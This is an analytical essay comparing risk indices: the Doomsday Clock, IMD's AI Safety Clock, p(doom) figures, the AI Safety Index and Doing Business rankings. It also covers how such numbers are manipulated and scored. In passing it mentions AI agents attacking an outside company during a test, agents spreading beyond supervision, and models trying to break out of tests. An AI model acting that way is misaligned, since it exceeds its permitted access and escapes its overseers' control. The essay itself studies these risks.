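IMD advertises real-time monitoring, and its dashboard may well have picked up the attack within the hour. But readers see only the clock's time, which has been updated at intervals of about ten weeks to nearly seven months. An official who consulted the clock in August to decide how seriously to take the attack would have seen a judgment made in March. IMD could have updated it sooner, since it says it will do so regularly "or as developments necessitate". The last two moves came in September and March, so another would be due about now, but no later reading seems to have appeared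 by early October 2026.

IMD may have left the time unchanged because it was waiting for the investigations or for its usual autumn review, not because it thought the attack unimportant. The unchanged time also doesn't prove that 18 minutes was wrong. An incident can reveal a danger that already existed, and in its March reading IMD had already taken account of agents spreading faster than anyone could supervise them. A gauge of slow trends may reasonably stay still in a crisis, as the Doomsday Clock did in October 1962.

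Unlike Rabinowitch, though, IMD had told readers in advance what would move the hand, and an attack very like what it described then happened. Readers would have learned more from a short note on the clock page, explaining that the team had considered the attack and left the time unchanged, than from a one-minute move. Without that note, they can't tell whether IMD decided to stay at 18 minutes to midnight or made no decision. If IMD does move the hand this autumn, readers won't be able to tell how much of the change is due to the attack, because the new time will also reflect six months of new models, laws and weapons.

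### Probabilities, grades and capability scores

A personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or *p(doom)*, is a headline index that one person can produce in a few seconds. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and the figure spread quickly. A percentage is easier to understand than a clock time, but similar percentages often refer to different events. IMD's clock page lists Elon Musk at 20 to 30 per cent for an existential catastrophe, Amodei at 10 to 15 per cent for a civilisational one, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10 per cent for human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. If the risk were the same in every decade, Hinton's estimate would come to about 3.5 per cent per decade, roughly a third of Hubinger's figure.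 The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives Hinton's earlier estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Bremmer (2026), in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, adds in his headline that the answer depends on who you ask and when.

Outsiders can check that Hubinger gave his estimate but not how he arrived at it, unless he sets out his reasoning. IMD dismisses such figures as speculative opinions, although its own team analyses a collection of them. People who worry about AI also disagree about their value. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, declined to give a number and said he did not find such figures particularly useful, according to 444's *Kötelezővé tehetnék az AI-rendszerek vészleállítóját az Anthropic társalapítója szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report on his BBC interview. He still called the risk enormous and said the industry had to change direction. Daniel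 Holz of the Bulletin responded more favourably to an estimate of 10 per cent, saying that people can finally begin to discuss these risks around the world, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with him. Holz was praising the figure for prompting discussion, which it can do even if it is inaccurate.

The AI Safety Index grades companies instead of the state of the world. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collects evidence about each company's published policies, safety tests and conduct. A panel of outside experts then awards letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company received better than a D for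 existential safety. Readers can see the grade for each area and check the evidence, so they can dispute a particular grade, which they can't do with a single clock reading such as 18 minutes. The grades are still judgements, and another panel might be stricter. A better grade also doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because companies' models could become dangerous faster than their safety practices improve.

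The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite index, and it measures what AI models can do, with no attempt to measure risk. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates it from the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No model has taken every test, and some tests are much harder than others, so Epoch estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

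$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale with the freezing and boiling points of water. Because Epoch has published the method and the benchmark results, a statistician can repeat the calculation, leave out a test she distrusts and see whether the ranking changes.

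That makes the index by far the easiest of these figures to check, but a ten-point rise does not show who can use a model, what safeguards surround it or whether it would try to break out of a test. Still, IMD could use such a score for sophistication and publish it beside the clock's time, so that readers would at least know how much that dimension had changed between September and March.

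## Does one headline number move attention and policy?

The Doomsday Clock makes the news every January, while few people outside the field have heard of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Defenders of headline indices think this publicity matters more than method, because a careful measurement does little good if nobody hears about it. But they also need evidence that the attention changes what people believe or what governments do.

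### The case for one number

A figure such as 85 seconds to midnight fits in a headline, and officials can remember it days later and compare it with the previous year's 89 seconds. The announcement also gives reporters a dated event to cover and photograph, which slow dangers rarely provide. People who have read none of the same documents can still refer to the same figure.

Rachel Bronson defended the clock in a 2021 interview that reappeared in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026). Asked why it had caught people's imagination, she answered, "Because it's simple. Because it's blunt." She argued that science can intimidate people and the clock gives them something to talk about. Setting it makes the experts very uncomfortable because they have to put all nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

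On this view, readers benefit from the loss of detail because few of them could weigh a missile programme against a climate model. Bronson pointed out that even an advanced climate scientist may know very little about another science, and she would rather leave the comparison to people who work on these problems every day.

She had made a similar case at the January 2018 announcement, according to Nextgov's *Shrugging Toward Doomsday*. She said it is easier to have opinions about the Kardashians than about some of the board's subjects, but the clock puts those subjects in a form in which "real people can have real conversations".

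Alexandra Bell, her successor, asked critics in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) whether a statement about existential risks from a group of scientists would, alone, "have the same global reach that the Clock does." It probably would not, since the Bulletin publishes such a statement every year along with the time, and the headlines are about the time. Joseph Cirincione, a former director of non-proliferation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the same reporter that others had tried to find a rival symbol and that none had come close.

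### Coverage, speeches and numbness

There is good evidence that the clock attracts attention. In January 2026 Reuters reported its move to 85 seconds to midnight, and local outlets such as KSL republished the story (*Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*). CNN also covered the move, as did Time Out, a city guide that doesn't normally report on arms control, in *The infamous Doomsday Clock is moving closer to midnight* (2026). Esquire first printed the Bronson interview in a special issue about wristwatches. The clock is also a recurring motif in Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, and Iron Maiden, Midnight Oil and Sting have written songs about it.

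Bell told 404 Media that more people than ever were paying attention and that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up, but the article gives no figures. Bronson said in 2021 that half the Bulletin's audience was under 35 and half lived outside the United States. Those figures don't show whether the clock attracted these readers or changed their minds.

Politicians also use the clock. Rogers notes that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, cited it at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. This is a good example of the shared reference that defenders have in mind, because Johnson could rely on delegates from nearly every country to recognise the image. However, he was already hosting the summit and needed a way to convey urgency. His use of the clock is evidence that it helps speechwriters, but not that it led any government to offer more.

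Attention can also wear off. Cirincione thinks the clock reflects the risk accurately but worries that it loses its power so close to midnight, and he wondered what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean to anyone. The 404 Media reporter had followed the announcements for a decade and admitted to feeling numb and cynical. In 2018 Nextgov's reporter, at his third announcement, imagined Americans reading that catastrophe was at hand, agreeing, and wondering what was for lunch. These two reporters have seen more announcements than most people, so they may have tired of them sooner than the public. Kelvey (2023), in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*, finds some hope in the numbness, since people can only tire of warnings about dangers they already know about.

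### What happens after a reset

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear technology at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told Kelvey that the clock seems to get articles written, but that "it never has" produced public outcry and radical change.

Wellerstein knows the history well, but his view is a judgement, not a measurement, and radical change is a high bar. He added that no organisation, however prestigious, can get the world fixed just by announcing that it is in a bad place. Kelvey gives the example of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Too many other things influenced those talks for anyone to isolate the clock's effect. The board's own record doesn't help, because the board moved the hand back after the treaty, which is evidence that diplomacy affected the clock, not the reverse.

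A smaller effect should be easier to detect. The Bulletin resets the clock at a predictable time of year, so a researcher could ask a few thousand people shortly before and after how likely they think a nuclear war is, and whether they have contacted a politician about it. She could also run an experiment in which everyone reads the board's statement but only a random half sees the clock time. That would answer Bell's question about as directly as possible.

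No published study of either kind seems to exist. After almost eighty years, there is no good evidence on whether resetting the Doomsday Clock changes beliefs or behaviour.

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality* describes a 2025 study in which Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig compared the clock's settings with American health data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Global Burden of Disease project. When the clock was closer to midnight, death rates were higher for Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, and lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes.

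Shared trends over the same years are a more plausible explanation for both results than an effect of the clock, which would have to harm people's health and also protect them from cancer. Since 1991 the hand has moved towards midnight with only one step back, so anything else that rises or falls fairly steadily over that period will correlate with it. The American population got older and HIV treatment improved, both for reasons unrelated to the Bulletin. There is also no comparison group, because the clock setting is the same for the whole country, and death records don't show whether the person had heard of the clock.

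Wars or political turmoil may also both worry the board and wear people down, in which case the correlation would be real but the clock wouldn't be the cause. Sinclair calls the work a first step with inherent limitations. Smaglik (2025), in *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, was less cautious, writing that the study shows existential stress may play a role in health.

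### Grades for governments

Researchers have learned much more from ratings of individual countries. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual Trafficking in Persons Report, which grades governments from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst) on their efforts against forced labour, sexual exploitation and similar crimes. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3.

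In *Politics by Number*, the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined whether these grades made governments more likely to outlaw trafficking. They chose legislation as the outcome because it is fairly objective. They counted a country as having outlawed trafficking only when it had banned all forms of sex and labour trafficking, with minimum sentences of three to five years.

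They used a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. In each year the model includes only countries that haven't yet passed such a law. It describes the rate at which country *i* passes one as

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots}$$

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate and each *x* is something known about the country, such as its civil liberties, the share of women in its parliament or the proportion of neighbouring countries that already have a law. If *x*₁ is 1 for countries in the State Department's report and 0 for the rest, then *e* to the power β₁ is the factor by which the rate differs between a rated country and an otherwise similar unrated one.

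With data for about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons put that factor at 3.6 to 3.9. If five in a hundred unrated countries would have passed a law in a given year, then roughly 18 to 20 in a hundred similar rated countries would have done so. The factor also varied with the grade:

| Grade | Rate of passing a law, compared with unrated countries |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
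| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list would be expected if governments mind falling below a line that everyone can see. Countries that fell to the watch list or Tier 3 for the first time showed little measurable difference a year later, but after three years they were passing laws at about twice the rate of others.

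Kelley and Simmons found little sign of the obvious problem, that American officials had chosen countries that were about to legislate anyway. Countries entered the report mainly because they had serious trafficking problems and enough information for the department to judge them. Those with bad grades tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made new laws less likely. But they had also more often ratified the United Nations protocol against trafficking, so the researchers controlled for that. The main results held when they left out the European Union, whose members had their own obligations to legislate, and when they left out the first four years of the report.

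Kelley and Simmons still write that their statistics cannot establish causality definitively, and the Tier 1 row supports that caution. Countries in Tier 1, the best grade, passed laws faster than countries in Tier 2, although their grade gave them the least cause for shame. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these countries wanted to keep their status. Governments that were already willing to act may also have earned good grades and would have passed the laws anyway.

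The grades also carried a financial threat. From 2004 a country with a bad grade could lose American aid, although this rarely happened. Aid by itself had little effect on legislation, and the grades seemed to influence even countries that received none, so the threat to aid can't easily explain the whole result. The study doesn't show whether the new laws left fewer people in forced labour.

### From data to a ranking

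The World Bank's Doing Business project comes closer to a test of the headline figure's own effect. It measured how much time and money regulations cost a small or medium-sized firm. Its later editions covered 190 countries and combined ten indicators into an overall index, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. The Bank began putting data online in 2002 but didn't publish a full ranking until 2006, so one can compare how governments behaved before and after the ranking was added.

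A 2005 paper by the Bank's staff, quoted in *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), argued that politicians and journalists easily understand a single rank, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

Doshi and colleagues looked at four measures of how hard it is to start a business: the number of procedures, the number of days, the cost and the minimum capital. All four were lower after 2006 in the average country. But governments were already cutting red tape before then, and when the researchers allowed for a steady trend, only the falls in procedures and cost still stood out. They estimate initial falls of about 2 per cent in procedures and 5 per cent in cost, and the statistical evidence for both is fairly weak. A clean break in 2006 would have been surprising, because the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, with lists of the best and worst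 countries in 2005.

By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. They gained about 1.03 places per reform, almost twice the 0.55 gained by other countries. Governments keener on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee, but the higher gain per reform suggests that officials chose the changes that counted most towards the ranking.

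The researchers ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals to separate the effect of a rank from the real quality of a country's regulations. All of them read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy, including 7 per cent growth and 6 per cent inflation. One group also learned that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. They then rated how likely they were to recommend investing on a seven-point scale. Those who saw rank 30 averaged 1.13 points higher than those who saw rank 130. Most of this gap came from the bad rank putting investors off, since the group with no rank averaged only 0.15 points below the rank-30 group, a difference that could easily be chance.

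Participants were randomly assigned the rank they saw, so the rank must have caused the difference in answers. But they had very little other information and no money at stake, so the effect on real investments could be much smaller.

The Indian government treated its rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index as important. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to raise India from 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. Officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and the central government then ranked India's own states on a 98-point plan. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but the index influenced which reforms he pursued. When India climbed thirty places, he gave a major speech about it. His rival Rahul Gandhi complained that the government listened to outsiders, and said it should ask the Indian people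 whether doing business had become easier.

Like India, other countries set ranking targets. The Independent Evaluation Group lists Indonesia aiming for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20.

### The parts a global clock lacks

These ratings share a mechanism. In Duke University's *Scorecard Diplomacy*, Kelley and Simmons describe the "itchy feeling" of being watched, judged and compared with one's peers. A government that wants to end that feeling can find out which actions would improve its score in the next round. When the State Department took Pakistan off its watch list in 2008, the country's interior ministry issued a press release crediting the minister by name.

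A clock for the whole world has no equivalent of that minister. The Bulletin criticises particular governments in its written statement, but the 85-second setting applies to all of them together, so each can blame the others. Because there is only one world to rate, the setting can be compared only with last year's, and a president who has been in office for six months can attribute last year's to somebody else.

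How to improve the score is just as unclear. The Bulletin publishes recommendations, and it moved the hand back after the treaties of 1963 and 1991. But no American or Russian official can calculate how many seconds a new arms treaty would move the hand, whereas an Indian official could calculate beforehand how faster company registration would change India's rank. IMD's AI Safety Clock has the same gaps. The AI Safety Index grades named companies in separate areas, which makes it much closer in form to the country ratings, though a company may care less about a campaign group's opinion than a government does about the World Bank's.

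The issuer's standing seems to matter a lot. Kelley and Simmons argue that indicators draw on the credibility of whoever publishes them. Doshi and colleagues counted 28,798 mentions of the ease of doing business index in online media from 2010 to 2017, almost twice as many as for seven similar indices combined. One of the seven, IMD's world competitiveness ranking, also names and compares countries but got only 973 mentions.

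Like the country ratings, the Doomsday Clock has prestige and a regular announcement. It may also influence policy in a different way, by holding the attention of voters who later support a treaty or a law. The studies of country ratings neither support nor rule out this effect, because they tested numbers that put pressure on a particular government.

### How Doing Business ended

The more governments care about a number, the more reason they have to pressure whoever calculates it. By October 2017, the World Bank's Doing Business team had finished an edition that ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China had improved, but other countries with similar scores had improved more. The Bank was then in delicate negotiations with its member countries to raise more capital, and senior Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their rank.

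In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, the lawyers Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) found that aides to the Bank's president then had the team calculate where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong. The answer was 70th, but management rejected including Hong Kong for political reasons. A few of the team's leaders then looked for data points they could plausibly question and changed three. China's score rose by nearly one point, enough to put it back in 78th place. For the 2020 edition, the team altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan on the list of most improved countries.

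According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, became directly involved in the efforts to raise China's rank. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and noted that many governments took a keen interest in their rank.

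The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business in September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital. Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had shown he was right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

Doing Business was a composite index with a published formula, but that did not prevent any of this, because the changes were in the inputs. An outsider who repeated the calculation for 2018 would also have ranked China 78th. One change concerned how much credit to give a Chinese law on which experts disagreed. Many indices that look purely mechanical depend on small judgements like this, and a ranking magnifies their effect when dozens of countries have nearly the same score.

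The ranking had also been influential despite doubts about what it measured. Governments had spent years competing on the formal rules that the Bank counted. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with surveys of firms, which found large differences between those rules and what companies experienced. In some countries ranked poorly for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than in countries ranked higher.

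An international ranking of countries on AI safety would probably prompt more action from ministers than a clock does. Its publisher should expect the same lobbying from governments, particularly if it relied on the governments it ranked for money or data. The Doomsday Clock doesn't rank countries, so governments have little reason to lobby the Bulletin's board over its setting.

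## Can a doomsday clock be wrong, and does it tell anyone anything?

Investigators could show that China's place in the 2018 Doing Business ranking was wrong because the World Bank had defined what it was counting. It is much harder to say what would show that the Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight is wrong. Critics tend to combine two complaints, that nothing could show this and that the setting is uninformative, but either can be true without the other. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is falsifiable but gives nobody new information. A friend's remark that a garage seems dodgy may be too vague to disprove and still save you a lot of money.

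### What would count against 85 seconds?

Anyone can check a forecast that names an event, a period and a probability. A rating on an asteroid scale, for instance, refers to a particular object hitting the Earth by a particular date. The clock's time has no date or probability, and the Bulletin has described midnight in several ways. The board could therefore defend its setting if a nuclear war started tomorrow, by saying it had warned everyone, and also if the next fifty years were peaceful, by saying that people had been lucky or had heeded the warning.

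Berezow (2018), in *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse*, thought the clock had already failed, because it had been around since 1947 and "we're still here". Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported in The Conversation (2015) that a journalist had put much the same point to the board that January. The board members replied that they were "not in the business of forecasting" but were warning the world of its plight. That answers Berezow, because a board that never forecast the end of the world can't have got the date wrong, but the board also concedes that the clock's time can't fail as a forecast.

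People at the Bulletin have sometimes claimed more for the clock. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired its Board of Sponsors from 2009 to 2018, described the clock in The New Yorker as "an easy way to gauge the likelihood that our species will destroy itself", as quoted in NextDraft's *Minutes to Memories*. In January 2020 he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that it was time to retire the clock, according to the blog Brane Space (2020). That same week the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) called the clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability to catastrophe. If the clock indicates vulnerability, it should be possible for its setting to be too high or too low.

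A few weeks after the 2026 announcement, Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the clock, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that it "is not predictive" and that this is the most dangerous moment in its history (transcript in Shapira 2026, *Doomsday Clock*). These views are consistent, since a doctor can call a patient's condition the worst in years without predicting a death. But it is hard to explain what "dangerous" means here without mentioning how likely the catastrophe is.

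Shapira then asked Holz for his probability of doom, and within a few minutes Holz had specified an event, a period and a probability, all of which the clock lacks. He defined doom as the end of civilization within about a century, in which some people might survive but without electricity, phones or functioning governments. His estimate was a distribution that peaks at 30 or 40 per cent, perhaps as high as 50, and he said he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20. He stressed how uncertain he was, and the estimate is his own, not the board's.

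### Seventy-nine quiet years

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year and call it *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then

$$(1 - p)^n$$

The clock appeared 79 years ago, so for three values of *p* the results are:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 79 years without catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
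| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3% | 9% | 95% |

A yearly risk of 1 per cent is extremely dangerous, since a world facing it will probably suffer a catastrophe within a century. Yet that world has almost an even chance of avoiding one for as long as the clock has existed. The years without a catastrophe are still some evidence about the rate. Someone who thought the three rates in the table equally likely in 1947 should now give the lowest a probability of about 63 per cent, the middle one 31 per cent and the highest 6 per cent. They have good reason to doubt the highest rate but can't rule out the middle one.

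Holz's estimate is consistent with the absence of a catastrophe since 1947. A 30 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century is about 0.36 per cent a year, and a 50 per cent chance is about 0.7 per cent a year. If those rates had applied since 1947, the chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe would have been between 58 and 75 per cent. This is only a rough check, because Holz thinks the danger has varied. Berezow's argument would have force against someone who had claimed for decades that the risk was 5 or 10 per cent a year.

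Sandberg compares the problem to working out whether a die is loaded by counting how often it fails to show a six. From the absence of nuclear war he calculated a risk of 1.4 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.036 to 5.1 per cent. His figures match a textbook method that treats every possible risk as equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a war, the average estimate is

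$$\frac{1}{n + 2}$$

The 70 years from 1945 to the start of 2015 give an estimate of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent. Eleven more years of luck or good management have lowered it only to 1/83, or 1.2 per cent.

Sandberg himself warns against taking the 1.4 per cent seriously. It sounds exact, but at least one of the assumptions behind it is probably wrong. Changing only the starting assumption to another standard one, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, would have halved his result to 0.7 per cent. The risk also changes over time, and warnings can change it. If alarm at the clock led a government to sign a treaty, the peace that followed would look like evidence that the warning had been exaggerated.

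He therefore thinks it may be better to admit the uncertainty and call the risk "unacceptably high". His own interval supports that description. Over a century, it implies a chance of nuclear war ranging from 3.5 per cent to more than 99 per cent. That range is too wide to plan around, but most people would refuse to board an aircraft with even a 3.5 per cent chance of crashing.

Another problem with a clean record is that only survivors can look back on one. Suppose a thousand copies of the world in 1947 each faced a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe every year. About 90 would reach 2026 unharmed, and in all of them somebody could write that the clock had been wrong since 1947. In the other 910, few people would be in a position to write anything. Holz thinks about the Cold War this way, and believes that people would not have survived many of the reruns.

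Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should discount their good record. The discount should be largest for human extinction, which would leave nobody to notice the failure, and smaller for midnight as Holz defines it, which some people would survive to see. Near misses partly avoid the problem because survivors can count them, though somebody still has to judge how near each one was. Sandberg mentions the Cuban missile crisis and the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, when Russian radar crews picked up a research rocket that looked like a possible missile.

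### A clock that could lose points

The board could make itself checkable by publishing a few forecasts every January next to the time. The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *N* forecasts it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

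In this invented year, three forecasters answer four questions. The board gives careful probabilities, a pundit is certain about everything, and the third forecaster always answers 50 per cent.

| Event during the year | Happened? | Board | Pundit | Shrugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country tests a nuclear weapon | No | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| The US and Russia sign new limits on their arsenals | No | 10% | 0% | 50% |
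| Global carbon dioxide emissions rise | Yes | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| An AI agent attacks an outside company during a test | Yes | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.06** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The pundit got three questions out of four right and did no better than the shrugger, because the score punishes confident mistakes heavily.

The scoring rule also penalises exaggeration, which matters for an organisation that wants to alarm people. If the board believes an event has a 60 per cent chance and publishes 60, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it publishes 90 to make a stronger impression, the expected penalty rises to 0.33. Over a few years, habitual exaggeration would show in the record.

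The score can't settle the probability of midnight. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The second gets a slightly better score in every year without a catastrophe, even if the first is right. This continues until a catastrophe happens, when the scores no longer matter. The board would therefore have to show its skill on more common events, such as weapons tests and treaties. A good record on those would be a reason to trust its judgement about the rare ones, though no guarantee.

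Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg, thought the clock was better off without probabilities. He argued in *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* (2015) that estimating them means guessing what future leaders will decide, and that it is much easier to say whether an unknown risk has gone up or down. Sandberg makes a similar point with the children's game in which the others call out "warmer" or "colder". This is a good defence of the direction in which the hand moves, but not of its distance from midnight, which is what a newspaper reports when it prints "85 seconds".

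Holz would like to formalise the board's discussions in a "doomsday equation". In his early attempts, each danger on its own gave a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild links between the dangers changed the result radically. Shapira suggested a table converting clock times to probabilities, and Holz said he loved the idea.

An equation would let outsiders repeat the calculation and see which assumption produced the answer. That alone would not make the answer falsifiable, since everyone using a formula with a bad assumption would get the same bad result. The translation table would do more if it stated the event and the period. If 85 seconds meant "a 40 per cent chance that civilization ends within a century", readers would at least have a specific claim to disagree with.

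### Hours and centuries on one dial

In January 2016, when the hand stayed at three minutes to midnight, the science journalist Michael Lemonick argued in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* that the clock's time is uninformative. He pointed out that a nuclear war could devastate the world within a few hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt and raise the sea by 20 feet. One minute on the clock could therefore stand for anything from a day to a hundred years.

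Anyone who has to act on a danger needs to know when it is likely to arise, and a clock time may not show this. One world might have a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war for the next ten years and no danger afterwards. Another might be safe for fifty years and then face a chance of just under 10 per cent of a climate catastrophe. The total danger over a century is about the same, so a board that used that measure could give both worlds the same time, even though the first needs a hotline this month and the second needs several decades of investment in energy.

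Holz answers that the dangers can't be separated so neatly. Drought and rising seas could drive tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes, the upheaval could lead to war, and the war could become nuclear. He sees little point in arguing over whether to classify the result as a climate risk or a nuclear one. He suggests comparing the world as it is with an imaginary one without climate change, in which the other risks would be much lower. This is a sensible way to think about causes, and it explains why the board wants to consider all the risks together, but not why readers should get only the total.

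Lemonick concluded that the clock measures the worry of the people who set it. He asked John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, how they decide on a time, and Mecklin would not give him the specifics, "just because that's the policy". Mecklin said he understood why people took the clock for a metric, and Lemonick replied that the way the Bulletin presents the time pretty much guarantees it.

### Is 2026 worse than 1953?

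In 2018 Krauss and Rosner, who led the Bulletin's two boards, told newspaper readers in *We're as Close to Doomsday Today* that the clock was as close to midnight as in 1953. But the 1953 setting was one editor's response to hydrogen bombs, while by 2018 a committee was also weighing climate change and information technology. Some critics, including Martin Hébert in DT Next's *Mobilising fear* (2026), cite this change of scope in arguing that the clock has outlived its usefulness. Gizmodo Australia said that what the clock "measures" had become so diffuse that it was hard to see any value in the reading.

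The Doomsday Clock can give the same reading in very different circumstances. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* noted in 2015, when the clock stood at three minutes to midnight, that it had last done so in the mid-1980s, when there were roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* contrasted the seven minutes of October 1962 with the 90 seconds of 2023 and called the whole enterprise arbitrary.

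A longer list of dangers need not prevent comparison across decades. Nobody in 1953 could have designed a virus with AI, so leaving that danger out did no harm. If each setting reflected every serious danger of its day, the settings could be compared even as the list changed. But the people who set the clock in 1953 and 2026 were answering different questions, and nobody has gone back to answer the present question for the earlier years. Statisticians who change the basket of goods in a price index usually recalculate some old figures with the new basket so that the two series can be joined. The board could similarly publish the times it would now give to 1953, 1962 and 1983.

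Simon Beard, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Kelvey in 2023 that one can instead read the clock as a measure of how well leaders are responding to global risks. On this reading, the late setting is justified even if the world is in no worse a situation than in the Cold War, because today's risks together require more cooperation and leaders are further from providing it.

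Beard's reading explains some moves well. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and signed the test ban treaty, and the Bulletin moved the hand back "on the basis of these steps", according to its answers to readers, which Transcend reprinted. The reading also fits the board's complaint in 2026 about a failure of leadership. It fits 1949 and 1953 less well, when Rabinowitch moved the hand because new weapons existed, regardless of what anyone was doing about them. More important, the gap between danger and response can grow because the danger has risen or because the response has weakened, and an official would want to know which.

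Holz gives his own reason for thinking 2026 is more dangerous than the Cold War, even though by his figures the number of nuclear weapons has fallen from over 70,000 to about 13,000. People knew they were in danger during the Cold War, he said, and a miscalculation becomes much more likely if the danger is the same but everyone thinks there is no problem. Readers can weigh this arguable claim about how wars start, but they could not have inferred it from the number 85.

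### The last minute and a half

Lemonick also noticed in 2016 that the board, with the clock at three minutes to midnight, had plenty of room to move the hand back but very little to move it forward. He wondered whether it would have to start using seconds, which it did in 2020. Kowatek's *Is It Time to Call Time on the Doomsday Clock?* likewise points out that the hand can move closer to midnight only a limited number of times. If the board moved it four seconds closer every year, as it did in 2026, the hand would reach midnight in a little over 21 years, whether or not a catastrophe occurred.

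The squeeze would matter less if the seconds had a stated meaning. One possible rule treats the quarter of an hour drawn on the clock as a linear scale, with no danger at 15 minutes and maximum danger at midnight. By this rule, 2026 is about 4 per cent more dangerous than 1953, when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight. Another rule doubles the danger whenever the remaining time halves. This scale never runs out of room, because any remaining time can be halved again. By this rule, 2026 is 41 per cent more dangerous than 1953 and twelve times as dangerous as 1991. Both rules use the same clock readings, and the Bulletin has endorsed neither.

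### One time, opposite news

The clock's hand did not move in January 2016, despite both good and bad news. The previous year had brought the nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement, but the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals, and North Korea had just announced a hydrogen bomb test, which Lemonick called a tiny fake. Similarly, the board left the time unchanged in 2022, when its statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described "some positive developments" that negative trends had counteracted.

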